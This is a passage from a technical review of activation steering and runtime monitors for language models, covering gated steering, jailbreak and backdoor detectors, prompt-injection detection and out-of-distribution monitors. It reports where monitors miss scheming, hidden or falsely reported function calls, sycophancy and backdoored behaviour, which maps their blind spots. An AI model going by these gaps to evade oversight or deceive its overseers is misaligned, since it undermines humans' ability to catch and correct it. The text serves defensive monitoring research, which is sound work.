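Steering every answer gave a combined score of 78.16, only 2.4 points below the score at the best threshold, and even that small gain is uncertain. Thresholds of 0.0 and 0.3 have identical shares of truthful and informative answers, presumably because FASB flagged every answer at the first check in both cases. A threshold of 0.2 should then give the same result, but its truthfulness is almost 10 points lower and its combined score is 4 points lower. This unexplained 4-point difference is larger than both the gain from steering selectively and the 3.4-point gap between the probe and prototype versions.

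FASB may also have been less selective than its name suggests. At a threshold of 0.4, it flagged 407 answers. Two rounds of cross-validation on TruthfulQA's 817 questions would have had about 408 test questions each. If the count covers both rounds, FASB steered about half the answers. If it covers only one, FASB steered nearly all of them, even though two thirds were already truthful without steering.

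The paper explains the sharp drop at a threshold of 0.6 in two incompatible ways. The main text suggests that FASB intervened too much, while the appendix states that a high threshold makes interventions rarer and later. The appendix must be right, because raising the threshold cannot cause earlier or additional alarms. At 0.6, most alarms came after token 20, so going back 10 tokens no longer reached the start of the answer.

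Selective steering has clearer benefits on text that rarely needs correction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained a logistic regression for each layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. For each token, it computes a probability h that the activation belongs to the toxic class, and the system mixes the original activation x with the steered one, T(x):

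x′ = (1 − h)·x + h·T(x)

The method does not backtrack, but its gate works from the first token, so it can act before the model has written anything toxic. The comparison uses each method at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, and MMLU is a general knowledge test. The table gives the percentage of toxic completions.

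| Steering | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Mean difference | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Mean difference, gated | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| Classifier direction | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| Classifier direction, gated | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |

The gate reduced toxicity in all six comparisons. It leaves ordinary text mostly unchanged, so the developer can steer toxic text more strongly within the same limits.

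Gating has a similar benefit for other interventions. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) inserted words that encourage further checking just before a model gave its final answer. Inserting them for every problem lowered accuracy by as much as 11.7% to 36.0%, and inserting them only when a detector predicted failure worked better. In image generation, *SHIFT* (2026) found that steering suppressed an unwanted concept most strongly without a gate, and that adding a gate slightly weakened the suppression but improved image quality.

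A gate can also check whether a prompt should be steered at all. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* that several methods that improved TruthfulQA scores substantially lowered scores on MMLU and maths problems. Their gate measures how far a prompt's activation is from the desired and undesired training examples, and weakens or stops steering when that distance is unusually large compared with held-out prompts of the intended kind. Both FASB detectors are contrastive and lack this check, so they can flag a maths answer just because it is slightly closer to the false answers than to the true ones.

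### Other ways to correct the text

Resampling is the simplest alternative to steering. *CARE* (2025) describes a system that holds the most recent tokens in a buffer and shows the user only text that has passed a safety check. If a separate guard model flags the buffer, the system clears it and samples again with the same settings. The paper calls this method simple but of limited effectiveness. If each attempt at a passage has an independent 90% chance of deviating, five attempts will all deviate 59% of the time. When the model always picks the most probable token, resampling produces the same text again. The buffer is also useful for FASB, which would otherwise have to delete words the user has already read.

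A fixed number of tokens can also be the wrong distance to go back. If a false claim began 15 tokens before the alarm, FASB keeps the claim's first five tokens, and the model may complete it in much the same way. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), a method for removing hallucinated objects, goes back to the start of the flagged word, blocks that word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. This works for errors of a single word or phrase, but not for a misleading argument spread over a paragraph.

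For maths, *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) leaves the wrong step in place and deletes only what follows. It then adds a sentence in the model's own voice saying that the two sides of the equation are unequal, without giving the right answer. The model can reason about this message, whereas a steering vector shifts the activations in the same direction whatever the error is. But such feedback requires a checker that can identify the faulty claim, and an activation detector provides only a score.

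*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies backtracking to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. A logistic regression with about 4,000 weights scores the average activation of the first block of text. If the score is too high, the system masks that block again, along with part of the prompt, and regenerates both with steering. Masking part of the prompt can disrupt an attack hidden there.

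Some systems avoid going back by deciding separately for each token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steer a token only when its projection ρ onto the steering direction falls below a logistic regression's boundary m. One of their methods adds

2α(m − ρ)

along that direction. With α = 1, this reflects the activation to the other side of the boundary. A token just below the boundary gets almost no push, and one far below it gets a large one, whereas FASB's strength jumps at the threshold.

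Herbster and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. Their token-by-token methods restored much of the desired behaviour and preserved general abilities better than steering every token. In long conversations, they also caused much less repetition. This is compatible with the poor results of FASB without backtracking, for two reasons. Their methods could steer from the first token, while FASB had to wait for at least ten. The dishonest instruction was also present from the start, so there was no honest beginning to preserve.

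### An experiment to separate the detector from the steering vector

FASB's two versions fill two of the four cells in this table:

| | Steer with probe weights | Steer with mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe detects** | FASB, probe version | not tested |
| **Prototypes detect** | not tested | FASB, prototype version |

Replacing the probe with prototypes changes the combined score by some amount a, and replacing the probe's weights with the mean difference changes it by b. If the two changes add up, FASB's results show only that a + b = 3.4. The prototypes could be a better detector than the probe (for example, a = 3.4 and b = 0) or a worse one (a = −2 and b = 5.4). In the second case, combining the probe with the mean difference would score 86.0, higher than either published version. Sadeghi and Becker separate the two roles, which makes this combination promising.

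Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the top row for toxicity, using the same trained gate with both kinds of vector. With that gate, the mean difference left fewer toxic completions than the classifier direction in the two Qwen models, but slightly more in Gemma (3.48% against 3.17%). Apparently no one has tested the bottom row under the same conditions.

A full experiment should use the same heads or layer in all four cells and match the side effects of the two vectors. Sadeghi and Becker's measure, the KL divergence on neutral text, would work for this if the detector is switched off and every token is steered. Otherwise, a vector paired with a detector that rarely fires on neutral text would look harmless. For small pushes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so a few trial strengths are enough to find the right one by interpolation.

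The detectors' thresholds should also be set to give the same false-alarm rate on good answers, because a probability of 0.5 can mean different things for a sigmoid and for a softmax over cosine similarities. It is best to compare the detectors at several false-alarm rates, since a comparison at only one could favour either detector by accident. In Sadeghi and Becker's test with Llama, a strict threshold kept 54% of the benefit of steering and caused 19% of the damage to correct answers, while a looser one kept 91% of the benefit and caused 63% of the damage.

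Most of the experiment would need little computation. If the system checks complete answers and regenerates flagged ones from the beginning at a fixed steering strength, the detector only determines whether the unsteered or the steered answer is used. The researcher can therefore generate both answers once and reuse them to test every detector. Sadeghi and Becker used this shortcut to test new thresholds, and the assembled results agreed with a real gated run on at least 99.65% of questions. With two vectors at three strengths each, seven runs through the questions, one unsteered and six steered, would be enough to test any number of detectors and thresholds.

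The saved answers also allow two controls without generating any new answers. A random detector that flags the same share of answers would show how much accurate detection contributes, and a perfect detector that flags exactly the false answers would show how much a better one could gain. The test should include ordinary questions as well as TruthfulQA, since unnecessary steering damages answers that were already good. Every detector would choose between the same answers, so the comparison would be paired, which usually gives narrower confidence intervals than separate runs.

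Going back only 10 tokens requires generating new text for each detector, because two detectors can flag the same answer at different points. This would take more computation, so it makes sense to do it only for the four cells in the table, at one matched setting.

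## Monitoring for known and unknown deviations

A monitor that only raises alarms needs no steering vector, so its usefulness depends on the detector and the threshold. Contrastive detectors suit deviations for which the developer has examples. For other deviations, the developer needs one-class detectors. In experiments, these have caught some unforeseen failures and missed others almost completely, often with many false alarms.

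### A contrastive detector for jailbreaks

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* introduces Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), a method for building jailbreak detectors. RCS uses the activation of the prompt's last token, so the system can refuse before the model generates a response.

To choose a layer, the researchers ran 100 pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmless and one malicious, through the model. At every layer they computed three measures: the width of the gap a linear classifier finds between the classes, the silhouette score, and the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. They rescaled and averaged the three, and this average had a correlation above 0.8 with the performance of the finished detectors. It was highest at layers 14 to 16 of LLaVA's 32 layers. Unpaired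 prompts from the training data gave a similar range, layers 16 to 18, so a developer without matched pairs can still use this method.

A small neural network then compresses each activation from 4,096 numbers to 256. Training minimises the sum

L = L_data + 5·L_sep

L_data pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes examples from different datasets apart. L_sep penalises the network when the means of the harmless and malicious examples are closer than a set margin. Removing L_sep lowered AUROC from 0.988 to 0.906, and removing L_data lowered it to 0.924.

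One version of the detector fits a separate Gaussian to each training dataset, with its own mean and shrunk covariance. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmless dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

s(x) = minᵢ D(x, nᵢ) − minⱼ D(x, uⱼ)

The other version uses the distance to the k-th nearest example of each class. The training set had 2,000 prompts. The test prompts came mostly from other sources and included a type of attack missing from the training set. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

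| Model and layer | Distance | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 16 | Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA, 16 | k-th nearest | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 22 | Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 22 | k-th nearest | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |
| InternVL3, 21 | Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |
| InternVL3, 21 | k-th nearest | 0.926 | 97.5% | 15.5% |

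The false positive rates are high despite the high AUROCs because the researchers set the threshold on held-out training data, and harmless prompts from new sources evidently scored higher than those from the training sources. The false positive rate at the chosen threshold also varied much more than the ranking across the 20 LLaVA runs. Its standard deviation was 5.2 percentage points, while that of AUROC was 0.001, and in the best run the rate was only 2.8%. The paper recommends calibrating the threshold to a false positive rate below 1% in production but doesn't report recall at that rate.

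The k-th nearest version is slightly faster, adding 4.0% to LLaVA's processing time for a prompt, compared with 5.5% for the Mahalanobis version.

### The missing linear probe

The logistic regression in the main results has an AUROC of only 0.617, but it used vectors from FLAVA, a separate image-and-text model, so its poor result is weak evidence about linear probes on LLaVA's own activations. The appendices do not test such a probe either. The only linear classifier on those activations helps to choose the layer.

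Some of the ablations suggest that a linear probe could do well on LLaVA. Without compression, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 0.950 and the k-th nearest version 0.961. Compression made a larger difference on InternVL3, raising AUROC from 0.810 to 0.950 for the Mahalanobis version and from 0.846 to 0.930 for the k-th nearest version. But the compression network learns from the labels, as a linear probe would, so a probe might achieve some of the same gain with about 4,000 weights instead of roughly a million. The experiments therefore show that contrastive distances can work well, but not that they work better than a probe.

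### Adding examples of a new attack

RCS could not reliably detect multi-turn jailbreaks until the training set included five to ten examples of them. Without any, its accuracy on 100 test conversations was 11.2%. If all 100 were attacks, as the description suggests, it caught about 11. With the examples added, RCS still worked on the original datasets.

The likely explanation is that the multi-turn attacks were closer to harmless prompts than to any known attack. The paper instead argues that a detector without examples of an attack becomes a one-class detector, which is not quite right because RCS still had malicious examples of other kinds. The paper also derives a bound on how many examples of a new attack a detector needs. The bound grows with the number of directions in which that attack's activations vary, but it contains an unmeasured constant, so a developer cannot use it to predict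 how many examples they will need.

### An easy test for one-class detectors

The same paper also tested a one-class detector on LLaVA's activations. The detector used a Gaussian fitted to the activations from 414 harmless prompts and scored new prompts by Mahalanobis distance. On JailDAM's original test, it had an AUROC of 0.994, although no attacks were used to fit it.

This test was too easy because the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, while the attacks came from other datasets. A detector could do well just by recognising the familiar dataset. The same method reached 0.977 with FLAVA's vectors, so it hardly needed the activations of the model under attack. A realistic test has to include harmless conversations from unfamiliar sources and several kinds of failure.

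### Testing monitors on unforeseen failures

Existing guard models (language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe) were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of failure their training didn't cover. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, has about 85,000 labelled training conversations and seven test sets with kinds of failure that the training data excludes.

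The guard model reads a finished conversation, and a classifier at its last token computes how likely the conversation is to be unsafe. This is much like a linear probe, except that training also changes the activations. For the one-class detector, Feng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations on safe training conversations. They then combined the two scores:

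S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·D(x)

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance. They chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they needed no examples of the new failures. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
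| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| False claims about function calls | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that the distance raises average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, but these averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unforeseen failures alone, the distance raises recall from 31.3% to 38.1%, a similar gain from a lower starting point.

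Perplexity, which requires no access to activations, helps nearly as much. Feng and colleagues trained another language model on safe conversations and used its perplexity as the distance. Average recall on the seven failures was 36.3% with this score and 39.2% with both scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard model with both scores did slightly better on these failures than a 32-billion-parameter one without either (29.9% against 28.5%).

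The benefit of Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on two choices. Using the original Gemma model's activations instead of the guard model's raised recall on the seven failures by less than one point. The permitted false positive rate matters too. At 0.5%, the distance raised the published average by only 1.2 points, and at 2% it raised it by 12.2 points. (The appendix with these figures gives a slightly lower result at 1% than the main table does, so they may come from another run.)

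### Why some failures remain undetected

Feng and colleagues plotted a Qwen guard model's activations along their two main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling responses also lay near this line. The guard model could already detect many of them, and Mahalanobis distance added little because their activations were not unusual.

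Insecure code and the two kinds of function-call deception lay far from the line. The distance produced the largest relative gains on these, but their recall had started near zero. In that Qwen model, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on false claims about function calls. The plot shows where the distance helps most, but it doesn't show why recall stays so low.

The weighted sum may be part of the reason. In the training data, function calls always succeed and the conversations containing them count as safe, so the guard model may give a conversation with a failed call a very safe score, which the distance then has to outweigh. If λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 2, a conversation with a guard score of −6 needs a distance above 80 to trigger an alarm, while one with a guard score of 0 needs a distance above 20. A larger λ would help, but it could lower recall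 on familiar unsafe conversations.

Separate thresholds for the two scores would prevent a low guard score from cancelling a large distance. If each threshold flags 0.5% of normal conversations, the two together flag at most 1%. The main experiments do not test separate thresholds.

The activations might also fail to represent the difference between a failed call and a successful one. Feng and colleagues point out that a model can discard distinctions that were irrelevant in its training data. If the two calls produce nearly the same final activation, no distance measure can separate them. Perplexity has a different weakness. Averaging it over the whole conversation dilutes the effect of the few unusual tokens.

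### Can known failures stand in for unknown ones?

Examples of other failures can help a detector recognise a new one. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. They also trained six separate guard models, each on one of those six failures, and counted a conversation as detected if any of them flagged it. With Gemma 2 2B, the single guard model detected 70% of the scheming conversations, while the six separate models together detected 36%. For hidden function calls, the single model detected 23% and the separate models 7.5%.

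On jailbreaks and sycophancy, however, the single model did slightly worse than the six separate ones, and the detection rate for insecure code remained near zero, at 0.3%. The comparison favours the six models, because six detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each can have a combined rate of up to 6%. Varied training data may therefore help more than these results suggest, but it doesn't cover every new failure.

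### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar material, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. The same threshold flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian reduced the rate to 7.6%, and average recall on the unsafe test sets stayed at 44.8%. It may seem surprising that so few examples make such a difference. Suppose the normal activations have variance v along some direction, and the Swahili ones lie a distance δ from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distance along that direction is δ²/v. If Swahili conversations make up a small share ε of the examples, the variance rises to about v + εδ², and the squared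 distance becomes roughly

δ²/(v + εδ²)

This cannot exceed 1/ε. With v = 0.01 and δ = 10, 20 Swahili examples among 10,000 reduce the squared distance from 10,000 to 476. A few examples have the greatest effect in directions where the other examples hardly vary.

Unnoticed deviations among the normal examples have the same effect. If 20 of these examples contain insecure code, the distance of similar cases from the normal data shrinks just as much, and the detector may stop flagging those cases. Adding flagged conversations to the normal data without reviewing them first is therefore risky.

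The remaining 7.6% is still far above the 1% target. Swahili is an easy case because the developer can name the category and collect examples of it. Real traffic contains many unfamiliar subjects and formats, and the developer may learn about each one only from the false alarms it causes.

### Anomaly detection on quirky models

MOOD's guard models read conversations after the fact, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model's own activations reveal its deviation. Studies of "quirky" models address this question. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob.

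The 2023 study combined linear probes with a one-class detector. It trained a probe at every layer to predict the correct answer, using only easy questions with Alice in the prompt. It collected the probe scores from all layers into one vector per question, fitted a Gaussian to these vectors, and scored new questions by Mahalanobis distance. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 at separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. They performed worse on three datasets (capitals, science questions and book authors) where the models' answers depended less on which name was in the prompt.

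Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were partly responding to the names. All the normal examples contained the name Alice, so a detector could flag Bob without representing anything about faulty reasoning. Their 2025 experiments therefore used sets of names, with new names in the test. On Mistral 7B, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

With varied names, Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Other measures of unusualness performed similarly. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its neighbours, scored 0.846 and 0.762, and its results across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance. A linear probe trained to separate common misconceptions from facts, a task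 only loosely related to the deviation being detected, did worse, scoring 0.642 on Mistral.

The one-class detectors generally worked well only where the two modes' activations were far apart relative to their spread. A probe trained on labelled examples would probably have separated the two modes easily in these cases too. If so, the main advantage of one-class detection is that it needs no labelled deviations, not that it detects differences a probe would miss.

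Unlabelled data from the test setting also helped. Johnston and colleagues looked for directions in which the test activations varied more than the trusted ones, and gave those directions extra weight. AUROC rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But anomalies were common in their test data. In ordinary traffic, where deviations are rare, the direction with the largest increase in variation could easily reflect a new topic.

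AUROC also doesn't measure how hard it is to choose a threshold, which is a practical problem in both studies. The detectors learn from easy questions but are tested on separating normal hard questions from anomalous ones. If easy normal questions score around 10, hard normal ones around 50 and hard anomalous ones around 60, AUROC can be close to 1, but a threshold based on the easy questions would flag every hard question. The 2023 study mentions this problem in a footnote but does not test a threshold.

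### Monitoring every layer at once

Without examples of a deviation, a developer also can't tell which layer reveals it best. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, therefore combine all layers. Their detector reads the last token of the prompt and computes what each layer adds to the activation:

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

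where hₗ is the activation at layer l. It then divides each coordinate's deviation from the normal mean by that coordinate's standard deviation, and takes the length of the result as the layer's score. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. Finally, the detector computes a second Mahalanobis distance from the scores of all layers, this time with a shrunk covariance that includes correlations between layers. The models have 28 to 48 layers, so this second matrix is small enough to estimate from 200 normal examples.

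Min and colleagues tested the detector on 14 backdoored versions of each model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt activates.

| Model | Attacks missed, all versions | Attacks missed, one version excluded | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | – | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | – | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

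The headline results exclude one version each of Llama and Qwen2.5 14B, in which about 77% of attacks went undetected. Min and colleagues justify the exclusion by noting that the backdoored behaviour also occurred without the trigger. The 200 "normal" examples therefore probably included this behaviour, which would explain why it didn't look unusual. Ordinary testing might have revealed the behaviour in these two models, but the detector did not protect against it.

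Using all layers helped most on Qwen2.5 7B, where a detector on the third-to-last layer alone missed 14.2% of attacks. On Gemma, that single layer missed 0.1% of attacks, compared with 0.7% for all layers together. The most informative layer ranged from 3 to 45 depending on the model and backdoor, so combining layers mainly protects against choosing a bad layer.

The detector also flagged between 62% and 100% of jailbreaks, depending on the technique and model, with false positive rates of 13% to 22%. It flagged from 27% (on Llama) to 92% (on Qwen2.5 14B) of harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, though a model may well refuse such requests. Because the detector only reads the prompt, an alarm indicates an unusual input but not necessarily a deviation in the output.

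Min and colleagues also tested prompt injections, instructions hidden in material the model has to process. The detector caught all the injections written as ordinary text in emails and programming questions. Malicious code was harder to detect among programming questions, where code is normal, and detection rates ranged from 43% on Llama to 100% on Qwen2.5 14B. These tests used normal examples from the same domain. General instructions did not work as a substitute, so a developer may need separate normal data for each kind of traffic, as with Swahili.

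On Llama, Min and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same layer scores, using labelled attacks that excluded the type being tested. The best classifier, a small neural network, missed 5.6% of attacks, compared with 9.4% for the one-class detector. As in some of the MOOD tests, examples of other deviations helped detect a new one. But Min and colleagues don't report false positive rates for these classifiers or a separate result for the logistic regression, so the comparison is incomplete.

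### Setting the threshold

Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10%, but the average rates on the backdoored models were between 12% and 16%. They attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200. But random variation should make the rate too low about as often as too high, so there is probably also a bias.

One likely source is the leave-one-out procedure, which scores each normal example after refitting the final covariance without it. The earlier means and standard deviations still include that example, so it looks slightly more normal than a new one would. With 200 examples, a new example's squared distance within a layer should be about 2% higher on average. If 4,096 coordinates varied independently, the increase would be about 83, nearly as large as the standard deviation of 90 between examples. Real coordinates are correlated, so the effect is probably smaller.

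Separate data for fitting and calibration avoids this bias:

1. Fit the prototypes, the covariance and any compression network on one set of examples.
2. Score a second set of normal conversations, sampled from the traffic that the monitor will see.
3. Sort these N scores and use the k-th highest as the threshold. If new normal conversations come from the same distribution, the expected false positive rate is k/(N + 1).
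4. Check the rate on a later sample, separately for each important language and type of task.

With 199 normal conversations and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score. The expected false-positive rate is exactly 2/200, but the actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so it could easily be twice the target. With 1,999 conversations, the threshold is the 20th-highest score and the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points.

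The calibration sample may contain a few deviations, which raise the threshold. Reviewing the highest-scoring conversations before setting the threshold removes this error and may uncover deviations that nobody knew about. After deployment, the share of flagged conversations is easy to track without labels. If it rises from 1% to 3%, either deviations have become more common or the normal traffic has changed, and reviewing a small sample of the flagged conversations can show which.

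### How many alarms are real

The table applies results from this section to the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, of which 100 deviate. The rates come from different tasks, so the table doesn't show which detector is best. In the first row, which uses the published MOOD average, only 45 of about 1,044 alarms are for outputs that deviate.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Caught | False alarms | Alarms per catch |
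|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOD, published average | 45% | 1% | 45 | 999 | 23 |
| MOOD, unforeseen failures only | 38% | 1% | 38 | 999 | 27 |
| RCS, LLaVA, Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 15.2% | 97 | 15,185 | 157 |
| All-layer detector, Gemma, backdoors | 99.3% | 14.8% | 99 | 14,785 | 150 |

These figures assume all normal traffic resembles the calibration data. If 1,000 of the normal conversations were in Swahili, the MOOD detector would flag about 984 of them, almost doubling the false alarms. After fitting with 20 Swahili examples, it would flag about 76.

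A second check can make such a monitor practical. If a slower classifier keeps 90% of the real alarms and removes 95% of the false ones, about 41 real alarms and 50 false ones remain. The production systems that pass a probe's alarms to a language model work the same way. However, a classifier trained only on known failures might dismiss the new ones that a one-class detector is meant to catch. Human reviewers may recognise new failures more reliably, but they can read far fewer conversations. If they have time for 500 of the 100,000, the false positive rate has to stay below about 0.5%. At that rate, adding Mahalanobis distance raised MOOD's average recall by only 1.2 points.
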